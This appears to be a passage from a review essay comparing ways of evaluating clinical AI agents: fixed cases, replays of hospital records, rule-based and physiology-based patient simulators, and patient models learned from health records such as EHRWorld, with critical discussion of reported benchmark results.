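An LLM called the environment controller reports test results and controls when the patient's condition changes. The paper describes the interaction as "closed-loop", although treatment has only a limited effect on what happens next. Within a state, the controller can return the scripted response to a treatment. For instance, the stroke patient's blood sugar rose from 45 to 120 after a glucose injection. But the states come in a fixed order. The controller moves to the next state when the agent declares that it has finished with the current one, and its instructions give it no way to choose a better or worse next state based on the treatment.

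Liang wants every model to face the same clinical course, which is also one of the main arguments for fixed cases. The drawback is that the course doesn't respond to the agent's treatment or delays. If a script has the man with pneumonia arrive, go into shock and then recover, an agent that treats him perfectly will still see the shock. An agent that delays treatment can take any number of turns before the shock occurs, because the script advances only when the agent says it is done.

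Ending an encounter too early has no physical consequences either. In one run, five copies of GPT-5.5 acted as specialists treating a drowsy two-year-old and voted three to two to end the encounter before giving a fluid bolus or checking blood sugar. They lost the marks for those steps, but the simulation had no later state in which the child could get worse.

### Several courses, several visits

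*ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by using LLMs to rewrite patient records as a series of "courses", each with its own complaint, tests, assessment and treatment. It contains 1,275 Chinese cases, with an average of 3.42 courses, and 5,804 English cases, with an average of 5.11. GPT-4o produced the English cases by rewriting published case reports to resemble hospital notes. It also wrote the first treatment plan for every Chinese and English case, because the sources lacked one. Clinicians checked large samples, but a high score on the first treatment plan means agreement with an older LLM's plan rather than with recorded care.

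The best models averaged just under 50% in either language. They were again weakest on treatment, and did worse after the first course, with Llama 3.3 70B's overlap with the reference treatments on the English cases falling from 10.9% to 5.7%. A medical student who answered 100 sampled cases averaged 87.5% in English, including 83% on the first treatment plans. The student's result is doubtful, because it would be odd for a student to match GPT-4o's plans that closely when GPT-4o-mini managed about 12%.

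Hou's group ran the benchmark in two ways. In the static version, the model gets the correct answers to earlier tasks before it attempts the next one. In the dynamic version, it has to build on its own earlier answers, and a mistake invalidates everything after it. In both versions, the patient's later course comes from the record. On 100 English cases, the dynamic version lowered three models' average scores by 9 to 14 points. On Chinese cases, three models' averages rose slightly, which the paper attributes to shorter stays. The sample may be a bigger factor than the length of stay, because one model's score for its first round of test-ordering roughly doubled even though only the choice of department comes before it.

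Google's AMIE group extended its comparison with doctors from single consultations to repeated visits. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes a randomized, blinded virtual OSCE that compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit scenarios in five specialties. In the study, AMIE used one component for conversation and another to draw up management plans from clinical guidelines. The scenarios center on decisions that UK NICE guidance and BMJ Best Practice discuss.

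Clinical guidelines give evaluators a better reference than one hospital's habits because they often draw on clinical trials. If a trial has shown that a drug prevents strokes, an agent that prescribes it to suitable patients is probably helping them. But the evidence for that benefit comes from the trial, and the simulated visits show only that the agent prescribed the drug when it was appropriate.

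### When the agent departs from the record

All these designs need a rule for what happens when the agent chooses differently from the real doctors. ClinEnv describes its rule in an appendix. When a new stage opens, the program removes the agent's earlier submissions from the conversation, keeps its questions and the replies, and inserts the real doctors' decisions. Lu and colleagues want later stages to follow "what actually happened in the hospitalization" rather than the model's errors.

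If a patient with pneumonia recovered in the record, he recovers in ClinEnv even when the agent withholds antibiotics. ClinicalMC goes further. Hou's group removed patients who died and, from the English cases, those who didn't improve, so every patient survives and every English patient improves, however badly the agent treats them.

In effect, the agent takes over at every stage from the team that really treated the patient, like a doctor starting a new shift. A replay therefore measures each decision separately and doesn't test how the agent copes with the consequences of its earlier decisions. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each of three decisions right would average 0.8 on a replay, but it would get all three right only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). On a real ward, a mistake in the first decision could also make the next two harder.

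The handover can also go wrong. After the woman with anemia had her endoscopy, the model asked whether she'd had one. The patient agent answered that she probably hadn't, and the nurse agent reported finding no documentation of it.

Poor recorded care creates a further problem. Suppose the man's doctors had mistaken his chest pain for a strained muscle, started a painkiller at 08:30 and only given antibiotics that afternoon, after his blood pressure fell. An agent that repeated their mistake would get full marks, while one that started antibiotics in the first stage would score zero because the answer key lists the painkiller. The later stages would still show the man deteriorating, despite the early antibiotics.

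Lu and colleagues accept that a reasonable alternative may count as a miss, but say this doesn't affect the comparison between models, since all face the same cases. That claim seems too strong. If one model has picked up the prescribing habits of American teaching hospitals and another follows European guidelines, the first has an advantage unrelated to which would keep more patients alive.

### What agreement is worth

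Supporters of replay can reasonably answer that agreement with recorded care is worth measuring for its own sake. Senior doctors supervise trainees similarly, by comparing a trainee's plan with what they themselves would have done. Most decisions in a teaching hospital are presumably defensible, so an agent that repeatedly departs from them needs closer review before it is used in patient care.

Replay can also show whether an agent adapts to new findings, which a fixed case can't do. Suppose a culture result arrives on the second day and shows that the man's bacteria resist the antibiotic he is taking. An agent that continues the same drug has made a mistake, and we can tell without knowing how he would have fared under different treatment. Hou's group sorted 200 errors by hand and included a similar category, failure to notice small but important changes.

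The condition is that nobody calls these scores outcomes. Lu and colleagues come close by reporting decision scores under the heading "outcome quality" to separate them from information-gathering scores. Their limitations section uses a better word, "concordance".

Knowing how often good doctors agree with the record would also help in interpreting the scores. ClinEnv reports results only for models, so it is unclear how poor GPT-5.4's management score of 0.17 is. If several experienced physicians worked through the same stages and averaged 0.8, the model would look badly deficient, but if they averaged 0.3, most of its shortfall would reflect ordinary variation in how doctors treat the same illness.

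## The case for simulators with written disease rules or physiological equations

In a replay, the man with pneumonia recovers on schedule even if the agent never gives him antibiotics. People who build simulators with written rules consider this the main fault of both replays and fixed cases. If bad care can't hurt the patient, the agent has no reason to hurry and no way to find out that a treatment has failed. They argue that the agent's actions must make a simulated patient better or worse, and that experts know enough about common emergencies to write rules for this. For example, experts know without a database that untreated sepsis gets worse over hours, and that a confused person with low blood sugar usually improves after a sugary drink.

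Written rules also allow tests of situations that hospital records rarely contain. Few records show what happens when a patient with obvious sepsis goes without antibiotics all afternoon, because doctors try to prevent this, but an expert can still write rules that describe the patient's course.

### Simulated patients in the US licensing exam

Examiners already test human doctors with simulated patients of this kind. Step 3, the last part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), includes computer-based case simulations in which the patient's condition can change because of the disease, the examinee's decisions, or both. USMLE lists 13 or 14 cases per exam, each with a limit of 10 or 20 minutes. The exam moved to new software in 2026, but its content stayed the same, according to USMLE's *Test Delivery Software Updates in Place for Step 1* (2026).

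Those 10 or 20 minutes are real time, while simulated time runs separately and can cover minutes or months. The examinee types orders, and results and treatment effects appear only when they move the simulated clock forward. In the demonstration case in USMLE's *Inside Step 3 CCS* (2022), a doctor sends a woman with a painful knee home with an appointment on day five, but she reports feeling worse before then. The doctor brings her back early, diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis and starts ibuprofen and methotrexate. She then improves, according to two messages, and the case ends after 17 simulated days. The examinee can't ask her questions, and the software chooses the drug doses, so the case doesn't test history-taking or dosing.

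According to USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations*, experienced physicians set the scoring criteria for each case, and an algorithm applies them. It gives credit for appropriate actions and deducts it for risky, unnecessary ones. A correct action may earn no credit if it comes too late or in the wrong order. In some cases, the best decision is not to intervene.

One practice case involves a 65-year-old man with a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lung and the heart. The examinee should release the air with a needle immediately. The examinee loses marks for ordering a chest X-ray first, because the patient could die during the wait, and also for not ordering one after the needle or chest tube is in place. A checklist with the item "orders a chest X-ray" would not distinguish an X-ray ordered before treatment from one ordered after.

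The score depends on what the examinee did and when, rather than on whether the patient got better. Timing matters because the patient's condition changes, but physicians decide in advance which actions are good. The best-known simulator for clinical agents works in much the same way.

### The Clinical Environment Simulator

Luo and colleagues proposed the Clinical Environment Simulator in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, arguing that static tests miss the "cascading effects" of medical decisions. Their design connects a "patient engine", which simulates the disease and its response to treatment, to a "hospital engine", which tracks beds, staff and equipment. An agent would work through a realistic electronic record system. If it ordered too many scans for one patient, another might have to wait. Luo's group also proposed adversarial tests with simultaneous emergencies and system failures,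 and scoring both clinical outcomes and hospital operations.

Yuan and colleagues describe a narrower working version. Twelve patients arrive during a shift and compete for four beds, six nurses and one machine of each type, such as a CT scanner. The agent is the only emergency physician, although it can call specialists. Within the patient engine, GPT-4.1 generates the vital signs, examination findings and test results within limits that the program sets. The experiments use only the default staffing, so they don't include the proposed system failures.

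An LLM judge then scores each patient's care out of five on each of diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and disposition (whether the patient goes home, to a suitable ward or to an operating room). None of the four scores is a clinical outcome such as survival, although a resuscitation emergency can lower them.

The man with pneumonia, whose hidden threshold is 90 to 120 minutes, is in the simulator's moderate class. Patients in the severe class, such as those with bleeding in the brain, have a threshold of 30 to 60 minutes. Patients in a third class never deteriorate.

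One of the simulated patients arrives with an open leg fracture and a damaged artery, in shock from blood loss. Suppose the program draws a threshold of 45 minutes for him, or nine five-minute turns. A full history and examination takes the agent two turns. Once he has a bed, a nurse needs one turn to give an ordinary drug and four to give a transfusion. An agent that examines him and then orders everything together can finish in time if enough nurses are free. Waiting for clotting tests before ordering blood would take too long, because the tests alone take 45 minutes.

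The agent gets little warning, because the patient's vital signs begin to drift only after the threshold has passed. If they cross a set limit, the program triggers a "code blue". The resuscitation occupies the physician for 20 to 30 minutes and forces a transfer to intensive care, while time keeps passing for the other patients.

The rule behind all this is short. Let $\theta$ be the hidden threshold, $A$ the set of required actions for this patient, and $D_t$ the set of actions completed by time $t$. Then

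$$\text{the patient deteriorates at time } t \iff t > \theta \ \text{ and } \ A \not\subseteq D_t.$$

On a literal reading, the patient deteriorates just as much after five of the six required actions as after none. GPT-4.1 may still show some improvement in the numbers it writes, for example by raising the blood pressure after a transfusion. But the size of that improvement then comes from the LLM's general medical knowledge, not from a written rule that a physician could check.

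### What went wrong during the shifts

Yuan's group ran each agent once on ten sets of twelve patients. Three of the agents were commercial systems with minimal instructions. The baseline added clinical tools and a handwritten operating manual to one of these systems, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Asclepius, the group's own system, builds on the baseline with a library of treatment guidance, three specialized helper agents, and a manual that another agent rewrites after studying earlier shifts.

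| Agent | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Baseline | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

All five did better on diagnosis than on treatment. Among the patients whom the baseline diagnosed correctly, 19% received no treatment specific to their disease. The baseline also got worse as the shift went on. Of the patients it discharged, admitted or transferred in the first two hours, 16% had received at most one treatment order, compared with 57% in the last two hours. With Asclepius, the figure rose only from 10% to 12% on the same patients in the same order.

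The improvement is probably real but smaller than the table suggests, because Yuan's group tuned the manual on six of the ten sets. On the other four, Asclepius beat the baseline by 0.63 points on critical actions. Its 0.31-point lead on timeliness was not statistically significant.

A fixed case could not have shown the timeliness gap, because it has no clock and no other patients waiting. In the simulated department, the agent falls behind because patients compete for its attention. While it examines the man with the broken leg, the 90 minutes allowed for the man with pneumonia keep running.

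In principle, a designer could count late orders by attaching a clock and a deadline to patients who never change. A patient who deteriorates also shows the consequences of inadequate treatment and gives the agent clues that it should change the treatment. One patient had atrial flutter, a fast and abnormal heart rhythm. The baseline diagnosed it correctly and gave a blood thinner and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. Over the next few turns, the patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 and oxygen saturation fell from 95% to 86%. A doctor would take those changes as a sign that something was missing from the treatment, but the baseline never added the missing drug. An unchanging patient can't test whether an agent responds to worsening vital signs.

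The timeliness score also partly measures completeness, because the judge can't award more than 3 if any required action is missing, however fast the agent was. The baseline's low marks for critical actions suggest that this cap applied to many of its patients, so some of the timeliness gap probably comes from missing actions that the critical-actions score already penalizes. The share of patients whose treatment was complete before the threshold would be a clearer measure.

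### What the agreement studies establish

Yuan and colleagues report two checks that Luo's group carried out on the simulator. The first tested an automated checker that flags implausible output from the patient engine. An internal medicine physician reviewed 2,802 items from 78 scenarios without seeing the checker's verdicts, and agreed with it on 92.5% of them. The second compared the LLM judge with a human rater on 48 encounters, some led by physicians and some by agents. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.93 for diagnosis and 0.86 for both critical actions and timeliness, where 1 is perfect agreement.

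The checker and the judge performed well, so the low treatment scores are unlikely to come from grading errors. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the patients' physiology and graded the care, Yuan's group had four other LLMs regrade the baseline and Asclepius. All four found gains of similar size on critical actions.

But the 92.5% is the rate at which a physician and a program agreed, not the share of outputs that were plausible. Even if every output were plausible, that wouldn't show that the simulator gets treatment effects right. For example, a physician could find it believable that a man with untreated pneumonia starts to deteriorate after 95 minutes, or that he holds steady for five hours. An agent that treats him after two hours would be late in the first case and early in the second.

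Agreement about timeliness has the same limit. The judge and the human rater can agree that the agent missed a 45-minute deadline without either having tested whether 45 minutes is the right deadline. Adding more judges doesn't help, because they all grade the same simulated courses. Evidence from real patients about how fast harm builds up with delay would help.

### Gemini as the doctor in BodyInteract

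Meincke and colleagues connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract and ran it 60 times on each of four cases. They compared it with 14,691 student sessions and with one emergency physician, who played each case once. Gemini received screenshots, lung sounds and moving scan images. Each case had a default limit of 20 minutes, and the clock kept running while the model reasoned, so the patient's illness could progress during that time.

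The simulated patients' responses affected what Gemini did next. In one run of the hypoglycemia case, in which a woman at home suddenly feels weak, Gemini measured her blood sugar at 55 mg/dL and gave her a sugary drink. When the level rose only slowly, it added glucose gel. In the pneumonia case, it gave the man oxygen through a nasal tube, but his saturation rose only from 89% to about 90%. It then switched to a high-concentration mask, and his saturation eventually reached 100%.

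| Case | Gemini completed | Students completed | Physician | Gemini's diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoglycemia | 60 of 60 | 74 of 78 (95%) | Completed | 97% |
| Pneumonia | 53 of 60 | 1,694 of 2,175 (78%) | Completed | 55% |
| Stroke | 118 of 120, with heart failure | 10,892 of 11,553 (94%) | Completed | 116 of 120, with heart failure |
| Heart failure | See stroke | 463 of 885 (52%) | Ran out of time | See stroke |

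Meincke's group reports Gemini's stroke and heart failure results only within a total for the three emergency room cases, so the combined figures for those two conditions are that total minus the pneumonia runs.

Gemini was also faster than the students, averaging 177 seconds against 285 for hypoglycemia and 443 against 620 for pneumonia. But a helper program clicked through the menus for Gemini, while the humans had to find every button themselves. The physician, who has decades of experience, ran out of time on the heart failure case after spending most of it on the menus. Timeouts account for 1,456 of the 1,568 sessions that students failed to complete, so their completion rates partly measure how well they knew the software. Any simulator with a running clock has this problem when it is used to compare people with programs.

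The 55% for pneumonia also depends on the answer key, because the simulator offered four diagnoses and accepted only pneumonia. In many runs, Gemini chose sepsis, reasoning that the man had sepsis caused by pneumonia. When Meincke's group asked it for probabilities during the case, its average for pneumonia fell from 64% to 47% as results came in, while its average for sepsis rose from 10% to 45%. The physician and 94% of the students chose pneumonia, so the accepted answer is reasonable, but the simulator's own heart rates and blood tests led Gemini toward sepsis. When a case has changing physiology, its writers have to keep the answer key consistent with the whole course of the illness, which is harder than matching it to a single set of findings.

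BodyInteract counts a case as complete when the user has carried out certain steps and the patient is stable. For hypoglycemia, the only steps required are giving sugar and calling for emergency help. In the three emergency room cases, Gemini carried out 22% of the recommended conversation, compared with 62% for the students. Gemini's omissions didn't affect the simulated patients' recovery. The company's medical experts vetted the cases and the study's physician reviewed them, but the product is proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily inspect the rules that link treatment to recovery.

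### Calculating the response from physiology

Developers who use physiological equations can avoid listing the required actions for every case. BioGears and Pulse are open-source engines that simulate the whole body. BioGears grew out of US military interest in medical training, and Pulse began as an offshoot of BioGears. Both model the circulation much like an electrical circuit, in which blood pressure corresponds to voltage and blood flow to current. Narrow vessels act as resistors, and elastic ones, which store blood, act as capacitors.

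A single-compartment version shows the idea:

$$C\,\frac{dP}{dt} = Q - \frac{P}{R},$$

where $P$ is the pressure in the arteries, $Q$ is the flow from the heart, $R$ is the resistance of the vessels downstream and $C$ measures how easily the arteries stretch. Blood enters at rate $Q$ and leaves at rate $P/R$, and the pressure settles when the two are equal, at $P = QR$.

With illustrative values of $Q = 90$ mL per second and $R = 1$, the pressure is 90 mmHg. Sepsis relaxes the blood vessels, which lowers $R$. If $R$ drops to 0.6, the pressure falls to 54 mmHg, which is dangerously low. A vasopressor that raises $R$ to 0.8 brings the pressure up to 72 mmHg. A full engine solves many such equations together, several times per simulated second. It also models reflexes, such as the one that speeds up the heart when pressure falls, so the final pressure would differ from these figures. It calculates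 how a drug's concentration in the blood rises and falls, then converts that concentration into an effect on the heart, vessels or breathing.

Physiological equations for each part of the model together determine the patient's response, so a patient who is bleeding, has a partly collapsed lung and has just received morphine needs no separate rule. The result also depends on how much of a drug the agent gives, so half the usual dose, the usual dose and two doses all have different effects. The rule in the Clinical Environment Simulator has no such gradation, because each required action is either complete or incomplete.

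The engines cover the heart and circulation, the lungs, the kidneys, parts of metabolism and a range of injuries. They work best for changes over minutes or hours, such as blood loss, breathing problems and anesthesia. They are of little use for cancer or rheumatoid arthritis, and they model a few dozen drugs at most. The order system in Yuan's experiments lists 5,823 medications, and GPT-4.1 can write a plausible response to any of them. This is probably why a group that wanted a general emergency department chose an LLM, despite the loss of control over the physiology.

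Other programs can control both engines, so connecting a clinical agent would be fairly ordinary programming. But the engines calculate pressures, flows and concentrations, so developers would still have to supply the conversation, the scan reports and most of the diseases.

### A sepsis simulator built from small rules

*Model-driven engineering for digital twins* (2024), from the University of Florida and the Mayo Clinic, argues that current knowledge isn't good enough to describe every organ with equations, and that most equation-based models focus on a single system. As a compromise, its simulator represents the first six hours of critical illness with sepsis as a causal graph, a network in which each arrow is a small cause-and-effect rule that clinicians have agreed on.

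Each measurement has one of five levels, from −2 (very low) to 2 (very high), and the simulation moves in steps of 15 minutes. A rule specifies a cause, how long the cause must last, the effect, the delay before the effect and its probability. Some rules also have exceptions. Three of them govern most of the paper's worked example, in which a patient retains too much carbon dioxide:

- If carbon dioxide rises from high to very high, the pH of the blood drops one level 15 minutes later, meaning that the blood becomes more acidic.
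- If pH drops from normal to low, potassium rises one level 30 minutes later, with a probability of 0.8, unless the patient has received insulin or the diuretic furosemide in the past hour.
- If carbon dioxide stays very high for 30 minutes, consciousness falls one level, with a probability of 0.8.

In the example, carbon dioxide becomes very high at 15 minutes, the pH falls at 30 and potassium rises at 60. The patient could start losing consciousness at 45 minutes, but the 20% chance of no change comes up twice in a row, so the level of consciousness first drops at 75 minutes and drops again at 90. Readers can trace each step to a rule and dispute that rule, which they can't do with a blood pressure written by GPT-4.1.

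Treatments enter the graph in the same way. The sedative propofol, for example, lowers blood pressure unless the patient is also receiving phenylephrine, which raises it. Developers can add a drug by defining its rules, without rewriting every case that might involve it. One demonstration version has 70 rules.

The worked example confirms that the software follows its rules, which was its only purpose. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether the rules are right and describes validation against real patients as work in progress. The simulated outcomes depend heavily on numbers such as the 0.8 in the third rule, which gives a patient with very high carbon dioxide an 80% chance of losing a level of consciousness every 15 minutes. At 0.3, the same patient would usually stay awake considerably longer, and an agent slow to help with breathing would look much safer. Experts can agree that carbon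 dioxide causes drowsiness without having good evidence for either number.

### What a written recovery rule can measure

In the Clinical Environment Simulator, the patient recovers when the agent has completed the actions in $A$. Suppose the list for the man with pneumonia is antibiotics, oxygen and fluids, but adding a steroid would save some real patients like him. Under the written rule, an agent that adds the steroid gets the same recovery as one that doesn't. If an agent gives the steroid but leaves out the fluids, he gets worse, even if fluids do nothing for real patients like him. If a researcher ran every possible treatment plan through the simulator, the best result would always come from the plan that completed the list soonest.

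GPT-4.1 might generate slightly better vital signs for the patient who got the steroid. The difference would come from what the model learned from medical texts, so it could at most reflect an existing belief about steroids.

The simulator can measure whether an agent gives standard care on time, which is well worth measuring when an agent correctly identifies a disease but sends the patient on without treating it. Evidence that the care helps patients has to come from trials, as it does when agents are scored against clinical guidelines.

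Standard care can also be wrong. In the 2000s, many hospitals adopted early goal-directed therapy for septic shock, a protocol that adjusted fluids, drugs and transfusions according to readings from a catheter in a large vein. Three large trials, published in 2014 and 2015, found that it saved no more lives than usual care. A simulator built in 2010 with the protocol's steps as required actions would have shown a large benefit from the protocol, because its developers would have written rules that made patients deteriorate whenever an agent skipped a step.

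Equations and causal graphs can produce more results that their writers didn't foresee, because many small rules can interact. Researchers have used metabolic models to improve protocols for controlling blood sugar, and the US regulator accepts a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of some animal testing. Blood sugar is a favorable case because the equations calculate it and controlling it is much of the treatment's purpose. For the man with sepsis, the circuit equation gives a blood pressure of 72 instead of 54 after the vasopressor, but it doesn't calculate whether he will be alive a month later.

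## The case for patient models learned from health records

Hospital records often show who was alive a month later, and they show which patients received a vasopressor, at what dose, and how their blood pressure changed over the next few hours. Supporters of learned patient models argue that a simulator should learn its transition rule from many thousands of such histories, because bodies vary too much for anyone to write the rule by hand. A liter of fluid can restore one patient's blood pressure and flood another's lungs, depending on the heart, the kidneys and what happened the day before. The causal graph for sepsis gives every patient the same 80% chance of becoming drowsier from very high carbon dioxide, whereas a model trained on records can estimate a different chance for each patient.

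*High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* adds that social and cultural factors also affect a hospital stay, which makes the whole system hard to simulate from theory. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three linked tasks: representing the patient's state, modeling how it changes, and using the result to support treatment decisions. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) lists a broad range of learned models, including models of brain tumors and heart ultrasound videos, and ChronoMedicalWorld, which simulates chronic disease.

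GPT-4.1 already generates vital signs in the Clinical Environment Simulator, but Mu and colleagues argue that textbook knowledge isn't enough to simulate a patient. They say an LLM trained on medical texts can produce a believable value at any one moment but fails to track the patient's condition over a series of treatments. EHRWorld is their attempt to fix this by learning from health records.

### How EHRWorld works

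Mu's group took its data from MIMIC-IV, which ClinEnv also uses. For each hospital stay, an LLM extracted the patient's age, sex and diagnoses from the discharge summary, and a program put the time-stamped tests and treatments in order. This produced 110,513 episodes containing about 17.5 million events. The group excluded stays in the top tenth for length or for the number of tests or drugs, so the data probably under-represent the sickest patients.

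The state at step $t$ is

$$S_t = \langle \tau_t, d, \mathcal{Y}, H_t \rangle,$$

where $\tau_t$ is the time, $d$ the demographics, $\mathcal{Y}$ the diagnoses for the stay and $H_t$ the history of events so far. Mu's group calls a test or examination an inquiry, and a drug or procedure an intervention. For the man with pneumonia, a simulation might run like this (the values are invented):

1. At 08:00, his history is empty. The state contains only the time, his demographics and his diagnoses.
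2. The agent orders a lactate test. The model generates a value of 3.2 mmol/L, which enters the history.
3. The agent orders antibiotics. The model returns an empty value, and the order enters the history.
4. At 11:00, the agent repeats the lactate test. The model generates a new value from everything in the history, including the antibiotics.

Nothing happens to the simulated patient between orders. The state contains only his background and what the history records, so he has no potassium level until someone measures it. The published algorithm also has no step at which a patient dies or goes home.

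To train the model, Mu's group minimized the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inq}} = -\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{inquiries}} \log P_\theta(v_j \mid S_t, A_t),$$

where $v_j$ is the recorded result of test $j$ and $A_t$ is the set of orders placed at that moment. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the laboratory actually found. Interventions don't appear in the sum because they have no value to predict. The model therefore learns about a drug only insofar as the drug helps to predict later test results, and an effect that nobody measured leaves no trace. The paper calls its training "causal", and uses causal masking, which hides later events from the model during training. That does not establish that the model has learned what a drug causes, since accurate predictions can still come with wrong treatment effects.

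Mu's group made the three versions of EHRWorld by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on these episodes. The largest takes about 1.3 seconds per case on eight graphics processors, so researchers could feasibly test an agent on thousands of simulated patients.

### Next steps and rollouts

Mu's group tested the models in two ways on 579 stays by patients who were not in the training data. In next-step prediction, the model always gets the real history and predicts only the next results. In a rollout, the model builds each prediction on its own earlier outputs, from admission to discharge, as it always must when an agent treats a simulated patient.

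| Model | Numbers within 25% of truth: next step | Same, rollout | Normal or abnormal (F1): next step | Same, rollout | Text results (F1): next step | Same, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRWorld-14B | 0.806 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.667 | 0.928 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.789 | 0.674 | 0.741 | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.722 | 0.554 | 0.608 | 0.449 |

On numerical results, EHRWorld-14B led GPT-5.2 by 1.7 percentage points at the next step and by 4.2 points in rollouts. Its advantage is therefore mostly in staying accurate over successive steps, as Mu's group intended.

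Accuracy falls in rollouts because errors carry over. Suppose a simulator adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a fraction $a$ of the existing error survives to the next one. Then

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so after } n \text{ steps} \qquad e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-a^n}{1-a}.$$

If the simulated blood pressure drifts 2 mmHg too high at every step and 90% of the error carries over ($a = 0.9$), it is about 11 mmHg too high after eight steps and heads toward 20. If only half carries over, the error never exceeds 4 mmHg. If $a$ is greater than 1, the error grows without limit. Real errors also spread between measurements. For example, a wrong lactate value can lead to a wrong blood pressure. Training on real histories also doesn't train a model to continue from a history that contains its own mistakes.

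In the rollouts, all the tests and treatments came from the record, where real doctors had chosen them in response to the real patient. If the record shows a vasopressor at 15:00, the model can infer that the patient's blood pressure had fallen, even if the simulated pressure was still normal. Each order therefore brings the simulation closer to what really happened. An agent would respond to the simulated patient instead, so its orders wouldn't provide this correction. The 0.716 therefore probably overstates how well the model would perform when used to test agents, and it doesn't measure accuracy under treatments that the patient never received.

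### What the accuracy figures leave open

Much of EHRWorld's 0.716 score could come from guessing typical values. For sodium, a constant guess of 140 mmol/L is within 25% of any true value from 112 to about 187, which covers nearly every patient. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a baseline that guesses the typical value for each test or, for next-step prediction, repeats the patient's last value. Without them, it's hard to tell how much EHRWorld has learned about individual patients.

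The closest thing to a baseline is a separate analysis of results that had changed by more than 50% since the previous measurement. EHRWorld-14B predicted 69.7% of these to within 25% of the true value, while repeating the previous value would never come that close. The model therefore does more than copy, but guessing typical values would still do well on some of these cases, such as a lactate that drops from 4 to 1.5 as a patient recovers.

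The comparison with other LLMs also somewhat overstates EHRWorld's advantage. On the average of its three rollout measures, EHRWorld-14B scored 0.765 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.618, but about four-fifths of that lead comes from text results, such as those of bacterial cultures. Some of the lead on text may come from familiarity with how one hospital words its reports. Only the EHRWorld models had trained on that hospital's records, and Mu's group didn't test them on another's. Still, the 4-billion-parameter version beat every general-purpose model, including some more than fifty times its size, on numerical results, so training on records clearly helps.

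The discharge diagnoses are a more serious problem because they predetermine later complications, such as septic shock, and can also reveal test results. The state includes a rationale for each diagnosis, and the rationale for a bloodstream infection could mention the culture that confirmed it. When the agent orders that culture on the first day, the model may already have the result.

Results that the agent orders together can also contradict each other. EHRWorld predicts each of them separately, given the state and the orders:

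$$P_\theta(V_t \mid S_t, A_t) = \prod_{j} P_\theta(v_j \mid S_t, A_t).$$

Hemoglobin and hematocrit, for example, both measure red blood cells and normally rise and fall together. If the history leaves an even chance that a patient has bled heavily, the model should return two low values or two normal ones. If it draws them independently, it will return one low and one normal value about half the time, and both then enter the history as facts. This mismatch becomes less likely as the history grows, because earlier results narrow the possibilities, but it could be common at admission.

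Mu's group acknowledges that errors can still build up over long rollouts. It also says its evaluation "does not directly assess downstream clinical utility such as treatment optimization", and leaves the comparison of alternative treatments to future work. By that account, EHRWorld is not yet ready to measure whether an agent's treatment helps.

### A sepsis model that agents can consult

Wu and colleagues instead use their learned model, which they call a Clinical World Model, to help an LLM agent choose treatments for patients with sepsis. The model takes the patient's history and a proposed treatment, and predicts the values of 42 variables four hours later. The agent can look at predictions for several treatments before it prescribes. It chooses from 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

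The average prediction error was 0.316, or about a third of a standard deviation if Wu's group standardized the variables, as seems likely. A separate part of the model uses a 48-hour segment of a patient's record to estimate the risk of death within 90 days. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. The blood-pressure equation leaves out death, so this part fills a gap, although predicting who will die is easier than predicting whom a treatment will save.

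To find out whether the predictions help, Wu's group had three LLMs choose treatments for patients in 725 recorded episodes, with and without access to the patient model. The researchers couldn't test these treatments on real patients, so they estimated their value from the records, giving more weight to episodes in which the real doctors had treated the patient as the LLM would have. They used three methods: doubly robust estimation (DR), weighted importance sampling (WIS) and a step-by-step version of WIS (WPDIS). Higher is better for all three. Extreme overdosing means recommending a high vasopressor dose when the patient's blood pressure is already high.

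| LLM, without → with the model | DR | WIS | WPDIS | Extreme overdosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.13 → 7.61 | 6.59 → 6.69 | 10.82 → 9.03 | 2.18% → 2.87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 → 4.05 | 9.09 → 10.01 | 13.98 → 11.33 | 2.58% → 2.60% |
| o3 | 8.32 → 8.78 | 9.17 → 9.98 | 20.38 → 20.17 | 1.57% → 1.72% |

Access to the model improved some estimates and worsened others, and overdosing rose slightly for all three LLMs. Wu's group found that the LLMs favored short-term gains. If the model predicted that more vasopressor would raise blood pressure, they prescribed it and neglected later risks.

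The estimates look doubtful because even GPT-4.1-mini, without any help, matched or beat the real doctors' scores of 5.06, 5.27 and 10.82 on the three measures, although it overdosed patients about 11 times as often. The overdosing rates are easier to trust because they depend only on the patient's recorded blood pressure and the recommended dose.

Wu's group also trained its own agent, SepsisAgent, partly by having it practice on the model's simulated patients. The agent earned a reward when a simulated patient survived and a penalty when it broke treatment guidelines. On the 725 real episodes, its overdosing rate was 0.14%, and it had the highest DR and WPDIS estimates of any system in the main comparison. Practice with a learned simulator can apparently improve an agent's decisions, even when access to the simulator alone doesn't. But a more accurate simulator, with an average error of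 0.292, didn't consistently produce a better agent. Using it raised two of the estimates and lowered the third.

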